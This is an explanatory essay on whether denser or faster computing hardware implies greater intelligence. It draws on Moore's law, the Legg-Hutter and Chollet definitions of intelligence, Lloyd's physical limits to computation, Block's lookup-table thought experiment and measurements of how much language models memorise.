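# Does growth in information density or computing power imply growth in intelligence?

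## What do information density, computing throughput and intelligence measure?

Whether growth in information density or computing power implies growth in intelligence is a question for computer engineering, artificial intelligence research and the study of animal brains. Since the 1960s, engineers have packed more and more electronic components into each square millimetre of silicon. Over the same period, computers have learned to play chess, translate between languages and write programs, and some forecasters estimate the date of human-level AI from the growth of hardware. That inference depends on several steps. Denser chips usually allow more operations per second, more operations per second may allow better performance at some task, and good performance at enough different tasks may amount to intelligence. Each of these quantities has its own unit, or several competing units in the case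 of intelligence, and a machine can gain a great deal in one quantity without gaining in another.

According to Intel, its first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had the same computing power as the first electronic computer, from 1946, although the chip was the size of a little fingernail and the computer filled a room. In this comparison, twenty-five years of miniaturisation made the machinery many times denser but did not change its computing power.

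### Hardware terms

Information density is the number of bits stored, or of transistors placed, per unit of area, volume or mass. A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between two possibilities such as 0 and 1, and a transistor is a microscopic electrical switch. A denser device does not necessarily hold more information in total. A warehouse of old magnetic tape can hold more bits than a modern memory chip, even though its density is far lower.

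Rubin, an AI processor that NVIDIA announced in January 2026, is a GPU (graphics processing unit), a type of chip that performs many calculations at once. According to NVIDIA's description of its architecture, Rubin has 336 billion transistors and 288 gigabytes of memory, or about 2.3 trillion bits. The memory chips are stacked twelve high, which fits twelve times as much storage into the same area of the package as a single layer would, without shrinking the memory cells.

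Throughput is the number of operations a machine performs per second. For AI chips the usual unit is the FLOP/s, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports an advertised peak of 50 petaflops for Rubin, or 5 × 10^16 operations per second, against up to 10 petaflops for the preceding Blackwell generation. A throughput figure means little without its number format, and the Rubin figure applies only to 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA's specification sheet lists the same chip at 4 petaflops on 16-bit numbers and 33 teraflops on 64-bit numbers, the latter about 1,500 times less than the 4-bit figure.

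### Model terms

An algorithm is the procedure a program follows. To find a name in a sorted list of a billion, a program that reads from the top needs 500 million comparisons on average, while one that repeatedly halves the list needs about 30 on the same hardware. NVIDIA suggests a smaller saving for its Rubin GPUs. In attention, the step in which a language model compares the pieces of a text with one another, software can keep two of every four comparison scores and drop the rest, which reduces the work that follows.

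A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. NVIDIA designed its Rubin chip for models with trillions of parameters, spread over many chips. A single Rubin can hold 576 billion parameters at four bits each, if its memory holds nothing else.

Inference compute is the number of operations a trained model spends on an answer. In a simple design, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so the 576-billion-parameter model would need about 1.15 trillion operations per token. At Rubin's peak throughput, that would allow about 43,000 tokens a second. But the chip must also fetch every parameter from memory, and one full read takes 13 milliseconds at the advertised 22 terabytes per second. This limits a single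 conversation to about 76 tokens a second, less than a five-hundredth of the rate the arithmetic units allow. (At the specification sheet's lower bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, the limit is 67.) Operators narrow the gap by serving many conversations with each read, and some models use only part of their parameters for any one token. Still, achieved throughput is not the same as peak throughput, and NVIDIA itself writes that peak compute alone is not enough.

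Training compute is the total number of operations used to fit a model's parameters. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, running at its 16-bit peak of 288 petaflops for thirty days, would perform about 7.5 × 10^23 operations. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate this total to the model's error in predicting text.

### How far the hardware has grown

According to the Computer History Museum, the 4004 held 2,300 transistors on a die of 12 square millimetres, or about 190 per square millimetre. Rubin has 146 million times as many transistors, spread over a much larger area. NVIDIA describes its two dies as "reticle limited", meaning that each is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, roughly 26 by 33 millimetres. If both dies are that size, Rubin has nearly 200 million transistors per square millimetre, about a million times the 4004's density.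 The remaining factor of about 140 comes from the larger silicon area.

The count fits Moore's law rather well. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. From the 4004 to Rubin, the average doubling time is almost exactly two years for the count and about two years and nine months for the density. Moore's law concerns the number of components, but writers often apply it to speed or to computing in general, which have grown at different rates.

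Hilbert and López (2011), *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, is the standard global inventory. It covers 60 technologies, from books and vinyl records to hard disks, between 1986 and 2007. Stored information grew by 23% a year and general-purpose computing by 58%. Hilbert and López (2012), *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, used slightly revised data and put the rates at about 25% and 61%. Over the 21 years, storage grew about 120-fold, from 2.6 to 309 exabytes (an exabyte is 10^18 bytes), while general-purpose computing grew roughly 20,000-fold. Anyone who argues from the growth of information technology to the growth of intelligence therefore has to specify whether they mean storage or computing.

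The two researchers measured storage capacity, which includes room for duplicates. They estimated that the DNA in one adult's cells holds on the order of 10^22 bytes, about thirty times the world's technological storage in 2007. Nearly all of it is the same sequence of three billion letters, about 750 megabytes, repeated in 60 trillion cells. The computing figures need similar care because they count an instruction per second the same way in a microwave oven as in a supercomputer. Until the mid-1990s, most of the world's computing capacity was in microcontrollers, the small chips inside cars and household appliances.

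Newer figures cover only AI chips, so they do not continue the old series. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, measures the world's stock of these chips in multiples of the H100, an older NVIDIA processor. The total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. General-purpose computing took about eighteen months to double in the period Hilbert and López studied.

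### Two definitions of intelligence

Intelligence has no agreed unit. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists, condensed some seventy definitions from the literature into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then turned the sentence into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

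Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning any computable situation that sends the agent observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum, though complicated ones still count. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it earns reward in chess and almost nowhere else. A crude program that tabulates which actions have earned reward so far scores higher than Deep Blue.

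The agent with the highest possible score is a theoretical construction called AIXI. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with what has happened so far, traces all possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its definition is short and includes no special knowledge or clever shortcuts, because unlimited computing makes them unnecessary. This is about the best theoretical support for equating computing with intelligence, but it applies only when computing is unlimited. K is not computable, so no finite machine can run AIXI. Even if K were known, Legg and Hutter add, calculating the expected rewards accurately would be infeasible in practice. AIXI examines every possibility, but finite machines have to choose which ones to examine, and that choice can matter a great deal to how two of them compare.

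Legg and Hutter also leave resource limits out of their definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. So density itself does not raise a system's score on their measure, and a room-sized machine scores the same as a fingernail-sized one with the same behaviour. They consider intelligence per unit of computation a central goal of AI research, but not part of what "intelligence" means.

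The measure has well-known difficulties. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that it is computable only in the limit, so a practical test is hard to build. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer used to measure program length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the preference for simple hypotheses that motivates the weights.

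François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, started from a different complaint. Developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data, and the purchase reveals little about how the system would cope with something new. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In outline, each task contributes

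$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the measure is a weighted average of these contributions. Priors are the relevant information a system starts with. Experience is the relevant, new information it receives during training; repetition counts for nothing once a learner has absorbed the point. Generalisation difficulty is the degree to which success on the test requires something beyond the simplest behaviour that would have succeeded in training. Suppose two systems reach the same skill, each starting with a tenth of the information in the solution. One needs experience worth another tenth and the other needs nine tenths. With everything else equal, the quick learner scores five times as high.

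Chollet mentions efficiency in computation, time and energy as optional additions but leaves them out of the main formula, so computation does not appear in the denominator. If a system uses a huge number of operations to infer a rule from three examples, only the examples count against it. More computing can therefore raise intelligence in Chollet's sense if the system learns more from the same evidence. If the extra computing is used to process more data, skill may rise while the ratio stays flat or falls.

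Chollet also locates intelligence in the learning process. A network that has finished training and no longer changes is, in his terms, a "skill program", a product of intelligence that is not itself intelligent. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines a related efficiency, useful structure gained per unit of energy dissipated. It accepts that a system that has stopped learning scores zero on this measure, but does not conclude that the system has zero intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, may end up measuring aptitude for its particular kind of puzzle. The test-taker sees about three worked examples of a change to a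 coloured grid and must apply the same change to a new grid.

In a sense broad enough to cover both definitions, intelligence is the ability to reach goals or learn new skills across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Capability is a narrower term that means success on stated tasks.

### Three readings of "implies"

The claim that growth in information density or computing power implies growth in intelligence can mean three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

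On the sufficiency reading, more density or more throughput always brings more intelligence, so one clear counterexample refutes it. For density alone, the 4004 seems to be one, since it was far denser than the computer of 1946 but no more powerful. A roomful of 4004s would have outrun the older machine, but that would be due to the total amount of hardware, which density only makes more affordable. For throughput, a counterexample would be a machine that performs many more operations per second than an earlier one but handles no wider range of problems.

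The necessity reading is that intelligence cannot grow unless density or computing power grows. A system that became more intelligent on unchanged hardware, for instance through a better algorithm, would refute it. Such a system would not refute the weaker claim that any intelligent system needs some minimum of memory and operations. That claim is hard to deny, but it does not imply that every further gain in intelligence requires more hardware.

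The last and most modest reading is that more computing tends to raise intelligence when the algorithm, data and everything else are held fixed. A single failure would not refute this tendency, but a flat result across a wide range of computing budgets and tasks would, as would a gain on familiar tasks that never carried over to unfamiliar ones. Historical growth curves cannot test this claim, because cheaper computing also let researchers gather more data and try more algorithms. The result of an experiment also depends on what is held fixed. A finished model that runs the same procedure on a faster chip gives the same answers sooner. If the training method stays fixed and the extra computing is used to train longer on new text, the system may improve on Legg and Hutter's measure by reaching more goals in more environments, yet show no gain on Chollet's.

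## Would the densest possible computer be the most intelligent one?

In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilisations move into "inner space", his term for ever smaller, denser and more efficient uses of space, time, energy and matter. They end up in something like a black hole, which is so compact that light cannot escape it. Smart thinks black holes may be ideal devices for computing and learning. If so, intelligence eventually ends up in the densest computer that physics allows, and the shrinking of transistors is an early step in that direction.

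Smart takes the idea of a fixed route from developmental biology. Identical twins differ in countless details but pass through the same stages of growth. He likewise expects civilisations to differ in their cultures and discoveries but all to condense, apart from rare developmental failures that stay in ordinary space. This would help explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. The hypothesis also predicts that a civilisation's stray radio and television signals should stop, without exception, as it starts to condense. Planets with signs of life should also be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy's habitable zone, because the older civilisations there have already gone.

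These predictions mostly concern whether intelligent civilisations choose to become dense. A civilisation would also fall silent if it died out or replaced its transmitters with cables. Inferring intelligence from density requires a separate argument that dense matter makes a better computer.

*The Goodness of the Universe* (Smart, 2021) restates the view as "our destiny is density, and dematerialization". Smart adds that the most complex networks in history have always moved towards smaller scales. He also believes that networks become more ethical as they become more complex and that machine-based life is inevitable, but he concedes that little science today could prove or disprove either belief. The claims about density are easier to check because physicists have measured something close to the trend and calculated its end point.

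### Energy flow per gram

The measurements come from Eric Chaisson, an astrophysicist who wants a single scale of complexity for everything from galaxies to cities. Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, proposes using energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system each second divided by the system's mass. The Sun gives off 4 × 10^33 ergs a second (a joule is ten million ergs) and has a mass of 2 × 10^33 grams, so its energy rate density is 2 ergs per second per gram. Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, extends the survey to galaxies, animals and machines.

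| System | Energy rate density (erg per second per gram) |
|---|---|
| White dwarf (the remnant of a dead star) | 0.002 |
| Sun | 2 |
| Plants, on average | 900 |
| Human body | 20,000 |
| Human society | 500,000 |
| Grey matter of a thinking brain | nearly 1,000,000 |
| Jet aircraft | about 32,000,000 |

The ranking roughly follows the order in which these things appeared in the history of the universe, and Chaisson reads it as a rise in complexity. It would be absurd as a ranking of intelligence, because a jet aircraft scores more than thirty times higher than a thinking brain. The gap may be wider, because the same article gives the whole brain 20 watts, which for an organ of about 1.4 kilograms comes to roughly 140,000 on this scale. A murre, a seabird that resembles a penguin, reaches a million in flight. A person on a bicycle scores 200,000, ten times the average for the human body.

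Chaisson proposes a measure of complexity, though, and does not claim that it tracks intelligence. Birds and insects have high values, but he writes that this "does not make fliers smarter than us". He thinks they score highly because moving in three dimensions is complicated, and he says the same of aircraft. He also allows for outliers and overlaps between categories, and finds no strong correlation between the measure and evolution among individual animal species.

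Even as a measure of complexity, it gives some odd results. A star ten times as massive as the Sun reaches about 4,000 while it fuses oxygen, more than four times the average for plants, and then explodes. Chaisson's explanation is that every system has an optimum energy flow and can't survive on too little or too much, so the systems that last are those that use energy well, not necessarily those that use the most. That seems sensible, but it means a higher figure is an improvement only below the optimum, and we can't tell from the figure alone where the optimum is.

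The result also depends on where one draws the boundary of a system. For human society, Chaisson divides all the energy that civilisation uses, about 18 trillion watts, by the mass of the people alone. He leaves out the mass of buildings and machines because he considers the flow through the human group to be what matters. But much of that energy flows through engines and furnaces, not people. His calculation includes the fuel that a jet burns, for example, but not the jet's mass. If the mass of machines were included, society's score would fall, perhaps far below the brain's.

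The white dwarf is the most awkward entry for Smart's argument. It packs more than half the Sun's mass into a ball about the size of the Earth, so it is hundreds of thousands of times denser than the Sun, but its energy rate density is a thousand times lower than the Sun's. Chaisson calls such an object not very complex. Energy flow per gram and physical density are therefore separate quantities, and evidence that the first has risen over cosmic history isn't evidence about the second. Neither is the same as information density. Chaisson rejects information content as a measure of complexity, partly because a lungfish has about 133 billion base pairs of DNA and a human has 3.2 billion.

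### One kilogram at the limits of physics

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated where the trend would end if the laws of physics were the only limit. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, he imagines an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre.

Its speed limit comes from quantum mechanics. A system with average energy E needs a minimum time to change from one state into another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from it. That time is πħ/2E, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. If each such change counts as one operation, then

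$$\text{operations per second} \le \frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

A kilogram of matter turned entirely into energy yields mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules, and the formula then gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. This total doesn't depend on the machine's architecture, because spreading the energy over N logic gates makes each gate run N times more slowly.

The formula does not include volume either. Two computers with the same energy have the same maximum throughput, whether they fill a litre or a speck. Today's denser chips are faster for engineering reasons, such as fitting more switches on one die, but at the physical limit, packing the same kilogram more tightly adds no operations per second.

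Memory does depend on volume. The number of bits a system can store is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states available to it, which is its entropy measured in bits. Lloyd estimates 2.1 × 10^31 bits for the laptop by treating its contents as pure radiation at about 590 million degrees. With the energy fixed, his formula makes memory proportional to the fourth root of the volume. Squeezing the laptop into a ten-thousandth of its original volume would therefore cut its total memory to a tenth, even though the number of bits per cubic centimetre would rise a thousandfold.

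The kilogram can be compressed until it becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, hundreds of billions of times smaller than a proton. Nobody has a complete theory of what happens during the compression, because that would require a quantum theory of gravity, but physicists do have a formula for the black hole's entropy.

| | One litre | Black hole |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 5.4 × 10^50 | 5.4 × 10^50 |
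| Memory in bits | 2.1 × 10^31 | 3.8 × 10^16 |
| Bits per cubic metre | 2 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^96 |
| Operations per bit per second | 2.5 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^34 |
| Times a bit can flip while a signal crosses the machine | about 10^10 | about 0.2 |

Information density grows by a factor of about 10^62, but the speed does not change and the memory shrinks by a factor of more than 500 trillion, to about the capacity of 17,000 Rubin chips. (The figures for bits per cubic metre treat the black hole as an ordinary sphere.)

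Compression makes communication between a computer's parts faster relative to their processing speed. In the one-litre machine, each bit can flip about ten billion times before a signal at the speed of light crosses from one side to the other, so the parts have to work mostly on their own. In the black hole, a signal gets round before a bit has flipped once, so every bit can in effect influence every other within a single operation. This is valuable for calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. For work that divides into independent pieces or needs a lot of memory, Lloyd recommends a larger computer with its energy spread evenly. In his analysis, the best density therefore depends on the problem.

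### Could anyone use such a machine?

A one-kilogram black hole evaporates in about 10^-19 seconds. In that time it could perform at most 10^32 operations, roughly five times Lloyd's generous estimate for all the computers in history up to about 2001. It is unclear whether a user could get an answer out. On one view, which Lloyd bases on work in string theory, a black hole processes the information that fell into it and returns it in altered form in the radiation it emits as it evaporates. If so, a programmer could encode the problem in the matter that forms the hole and read the result from subtle correlations in the radiation.

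One kilogram is a harsh test of Smart's hypothesis, since a civilisation could use much more. A black hole's memory grows with the square of its mass and its lifetime with the cube. By Lloyd's formulas, a hole of about 560 billion tonnes would hold as many bits per kilogram as the one-litre laptop, and its parts would be far better connected. This is the best case for his hypothesis that the physics offers. But heavier black holes are less dense. Doubling the mass doubles the radius, so the volume grows eightfold but the memory only fourfold. The extra memory therefore comes from using more matter, with fewer bits per litre. A hole of that size would also take more than 10^17 years to evaporate, so its answers would arrive too late to earn much reward on Legg and Hutter's measure.

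To use all its memory, the one-litre laptop must turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. Every machine also makes errors, and correcting them means getting rid of the unwanted information as heat. The laptop would overheat unless fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even at that error rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun. It would score around 4 × 10^30 on Chaisson's scale, far above every entry in his survey and presumably well past any optimum.

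Engineers keep ordinary computers far from these limits partly on purpose. These computers use billions of electrons to store a bit when one particle could do it, and the redundancy makes the bit stable and easy to control. Designers of quantum computers, which can store a bit on a single atomic nucleus, work at low energies and temperatures for the same reason. Lloyd thinks memory could still get a good part of the way to its limit. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10^25 nuclei, and if most of them stored one bit each, no explosion would be necessary. Input and output would then be the bottleneck. Reading even 10^23 bits one after another, at a trillion bits a second, would take thousands of years.

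### Operations without a program

Even if engineers overcame all of this, the machine's throughput would not amount to intelligence, because the limits count operations in Lloyd's sense, meaning any change from one distinguishable physical state to another. An atomic nucleus flipping from spin up to spin down is one operation, whether the spin represents a digit in a calculation or nothing. Scientific American's *Black Hole Computers* states that to a physicist all physical systems are computers, and that rocks and atom bombs process information too.

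Lloyd gives the example of two heavy atomic nuclei colliding in an accelerator, where there is time for about 10,000 operations on about 10,000 bits. Experimenters can "program" the collision to some extent by choosing how the nuclei are moving beforehand. But the collision computes only its own outcome, and, as Lloyd notes, nobody expects to use it for tasks such as word processing.

Imagined side by side, two one-litre boxes each contain a kilogram of matter converted into hot plasma. In the first, an engineer with perfect control has arranged the particles so that their motion carries out a useful program. In the second, the matter has simply exploded. The boxes have the same density, temperature and energy, and so the same limits on speed and memory. They would also look alike from outside, since Lloyd notes that a computer running at full capacity would appear to an observer as a random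 hot gas. They differ only in which of about 2^(2 × 10^31) possible states the particles occupy. Yet the first box might be very intelligent, while the second would earn no more reward than chance on Legg and Hutter's measure.

Although this is a thought experiment, it is a cleaner counterexample to the sufficiency reading than any comparison of real machines. A defender of that reading can always say that a little more density or speed would have been enough in a real machine, but this computer already has the most speed and memory possible for its mass and volume.

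Even if dense matter is easy to program, some person or process still has to find a good program among all the useless ones it could run. Lloyd offers some support for thinking that it is easy to program. A system is computationally universal if a suitable starting state can make it carry out any digital calculation. He thinks most physical systems are universal, since almost any quantum system with controllable interactions is, but he leaves open whether this is true of plasmas and black holes.

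### How far blind search would get

With unlimited computing power, as AIXI has, a computer could find the program by trying everything. Lloyd's work lets us calculate how much computing a limited universe can do.

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applies the same speed limit to all the matter in the observable universe. Multiplying the energy of that matter by the age of the universe and dividing by ħ gives about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, on about 10^90 bits. This is a straightforward upper bound on what a single computer made of all that matter could have done. Lloyd also discusses the more controversial idea that the universe is actually performing a computation. In that case, he says, most of the operations are particles moving and interacting, so the universe is mainly "computing" its own behaviour.

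If the cosmic computer had spent its whole history on one search, testing one candidate per operation, it could have tested 10^120 candidates. That is about 2^399, enough to try every string of 399 bits, or about fifty characters of plain text. Lloyd's estimate is rough, but an error of a factor of ten would change this length by only about three bits, because each additional bit doubles the number of candidates. Quantum computers could at best double the length to about 800 bits, because the fastest known quantum method for unstructured search needs roughly the square root of the usual number of steps.

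In one second, the ultimate laptop could try every string of 168 bits, and in ten billion years, every string of about 227 bits. A chip that tested 5 × 10^16 candidates a second, one for each of Rubin's advertised operations, could try every string of 55 bits in a second. Making the search 10^34 times faster therefore adds only 113 bits, or about fourteen characters, to the length of string that can be searched in a second. Most useful programs are longer than one line, and a single Rubin chip has trillions of bits of memory. No physically possible growth in computing power would let anyone find the best contents for that memory by trying every possibility.

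Information about the problem can make the search far shorter. Suppose the task is to guess a secret number of 399 bits. If the only reply to a wrong guess is "wrong", the search may take as many operations as the universe could have performed so far. If the reply is "higher" or "lower", each guess can halve the remaining range, and 399 guesses are enough. Most real problems fall between these extremes. A system that can find and use a problem's structure gains more from doing so than it could from any amount of compression, although it still needs some hardware to run on.

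### Selection as a reply

Smart could accept most of this. He does not claim that every dense object is intelligent, and no process selected a white dwarf or a ball of plasma for what it can do. He describes life as a network that has organised itself, under selection, to become more stable, resilient and intelligent. His best reply is that selection supplies the missing program. On this view, the systems that survive over time are those that use density well, so density and intelligence rise together in the most complex systems.

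This reply is partly right. Selection did produce brains without a designer, and competition between chip makers has kept transistors shrinking for half a century. (Whether animals with more tightly packed neurons think better is a question for biologists.) But if selection has to pick out the few dense systems that work from the many that don't, density isn't sufficient for intelligence. The explanation is selection, with density as one of the things it acts on. That leaves the weaker claim that density tends to help, which doesn't imply that a black hole would be the most intelligent computer.

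It is also doubtful that selection pushes so steadily in one direction. A commenter on Smart's essay asked what he meant by a "network" and what evidence connected it with evolution as biologists understand it. Smart replied that the question may be difficult to answer well today, and pointed to the constant exchange of signals and genes among living things. The commenter also suspected survivorship bias in one of Smart's biological examples, the growing stability of an organism as it matures. Smart rejected this, but a similar worry applies to his history of networks. Anyone who looks only at the most complex systems of each age will see complexity rising, even if other systems are not becoming more complex.

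Chaisson's survey covers energy flow rather than density, but it is the nearest thing to data on such trends, and it includes cases that run against them. Cold-blooded animals use much less energy per gram than mammals and birds, yet they remain far more abundant, both in species and in individuals. Chaisson suggests that penguins gave up flying for swimming because flight took too much energy. Selection favors whatever helps organisms survive and reproduce in a particular environment, and sometimes that is a simpler design that uses less energy.

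The same holds for computers. Each step towards higher density shortens the path between parts, which helps with some problems, but at the physical limit it reduces memory and makes errors harder to control. A process that selects for intelligence should stop compressing when the next step would do more harm than good. Smart would need to show that this point lies at or near a black hole for the problems that advanced civilisations want to solve. His own example of such a problem gives this little support, because it seems to require a very large memory. He expects civilisations that have reached their black holes to meet and compare everything that each has learned.

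## Does storing more information make a system more intelligent?

A table that lists the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers has 10^20 entries, because each number can take ten billion values (counting those that start with zeros). At 35 bits per sum, the table takes up about 440 exabytes, more than all the world's storage devices could hold in 2007 by Hilbert and López's estimate. A child can learn to add the same numbers from the hundred sums of two single digits and a few lines on how to carry. The child's method also works for longer numbers, while extending the table to eleven-digit numbers would require a hundred times as many entries.

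Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), uses a harder version of this example: adding up a list of twenty ten-digit numbers. Such a list fits on a page, but a table of all possible lists would have 10^200 entries. Even at one bit per entry, the table would need 10^110 times the capacity of Lloyd's computer made of the whole observable universe. Storing only 10^20 of the answers would hardly help, because the chance that the table contained a randomly drawn list would be 1 in 10^180. Levesque's written rule for the same task consists of the ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and four short procedures, and he compares it to a pamphlet.

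A larger table has some use for a person who already knows the rule. With a table of 10,000 entries, they can add two columns of digits at a time and halve the number of steps. With the full table of 10^20 entries, they can add whole ten-digit numbers at a time. Levesque counts both methods as real addition, in base 100 and base ten billion. But the giant table takes 10^18 times as much storage as the child's table and only cuts the number of steps to about a tenth. The extra storage makes addition faster but doesn't extend the range of problems, because the child's method already covered them all.

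*Artificial Addition* is a parable about a world where nobody has worked out the rule for addition. Pocket calculators there contain a table of sums for numbers up to a hundred, which experts have typed in by hand. Engineers could double the range by quadrupling the table, and they might well regard this as progress towards a machine that can add.

### A machine that converses from a table

The philosopher Ned Block applied the same idea to conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, so he isn't asking whether one system is more intelligent than another. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour with one party replying sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might choose the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

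A visitor types a sentence, and the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the visitor answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can reply sensibly to anything a visitor could type within the hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his games look brilliant because of the grandmasters' skill.

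Block thinks the argument extends to a robot whose table covers everything its senses could register, so that it acts in every situation as intelligently as a person. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence counts only behaviour, so the robot would score as well as the person it copies, but on Chollet's measure it would score zero because it started with every answer and had nothing left to generalise. Anyone convinced by Block's toaster verdict therefore has a reason to prefer Chollet's definition, at least for systems that store a great deal. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, takes a middle position, accepting that his machine lacks intelligence but attributing this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

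One objection is that nobody could build the table. Block estimates that it would contain 10^1500 conversations, assuming a hundred sentences in an hour and 10^15 meaningful sentences (a figure he calls arbitrary) to choose from each time. He answers that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and that a machine we can coherently imagine is enough to refute such a claim. He also speculates that matter somewhere in the universe might be infinitely divisible. In that case a given space could hold unlimited information, and the table might fit into a volume the size of a human head.

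Lloyd's limits rule this out for matter as physicists know it, but the speculation is still useful because it isolates the effect of density. If storage became dense enough, Block's machine would shrink from larger than the observable universe to the size of a head. It would still search the same list in the same way and print the same replies. However intelligent one considers the machine, this enormous increase in information density would not change its intelligence.

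### Is a small program evidence of understanding?

Several philosophers and computer scientists have turned the size objection into a positive argument in reply to John Searle, who imagined sitting in a room with a book of instructions that let him answer messages in Chinese without understanding the language. They say the book can't be a giant table of answers, because that table would be too large to exist. They argue that any explanation of how a smaller book could produce good answers to so many messages will have to include representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning.

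Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, reports this argument and calls it extremely interesting, but he is reluctant to take a position on whether a compact program would have a mind when a table with identical replies would not. He concludes more modestly that some program could pass for a person in principle. Two people exchange a limited number of bits before each decides that the other is conscious, and Aaronson sets a generous limit of 10^20, so a finite table could reproduce one side of any such conversation. Anyone who thinks that no computer could ever pass for a person therefore has to argue about the memory and time a program would need.

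Levesque goes further than Aaronson. He argues that once the table is too large to build, the only way to get twenty-number sums right is to break the numbers into parts, work on those and combine the results, and that any general procedure that does this *is* addition. Since conversation is far more complex than addition, he concludes that nobody could fake it either. His argument about addition is convincing because we can see what a short program for it has to do. It is weaker when extended to conversation, since nobody knows what a short program for conversation would have to contain.

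A program's small size alone is little evidence of understanding. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitates a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. It picks out words such as "father" and prints a stock reply, and people found it surprisingly convincing in short conversations. Block suggests that a modest table combined with enough such tricks might do as well as most people in an hour's test. So a small program is better evidence of understanding the more kinds of cases it handles well, including cases its makers didn't foresee.

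Chess players use lookup tables called endgame tablebases, which list the outcome of every position with only a few pieces left on the board. The complete sets stop at seven pieces, including the kings, and take up many terabytes. A program that looks up its moves in these tables plays perfectly without planning anything. The tables have no entries for positions with more pieces, so chess engines have to use other methods there.

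### How many bits a language model can hold

A language model is harder to classify than a table or a rule because it stores facts and general skills in the same parameters. But researchers have measured how much it can store.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, which together contain about 48 bits. Because the details were random, a model could only get them right by storing them. They added up each model's errors on the words that carried facts, ignoring filler such as "was born on", and used the total to calculate the minimum number of bits the model must have stored. Models of very different shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, and none stored more than 2.3. When trained on each fact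 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

A model can store a fact without being able to use it. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, a model trained on a single wording of each biography could memorise it word for word and still fail almost every question about it. Models trained on many wordings of the same facts could answer questions and learn to make comparisons, such as which of two people was born first. Irrelevant text can also crowd out useful facts. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Putting a label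 in front of the useful passages, much like a website's name, reduced that loss to a factor of two.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on meaningless sequences of 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so that each token carried exactly 11 bits. They counted a sequence as memorised if it could be encoded in fewer bits with the model than without it. The total amount memorised rose with the amount of training data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

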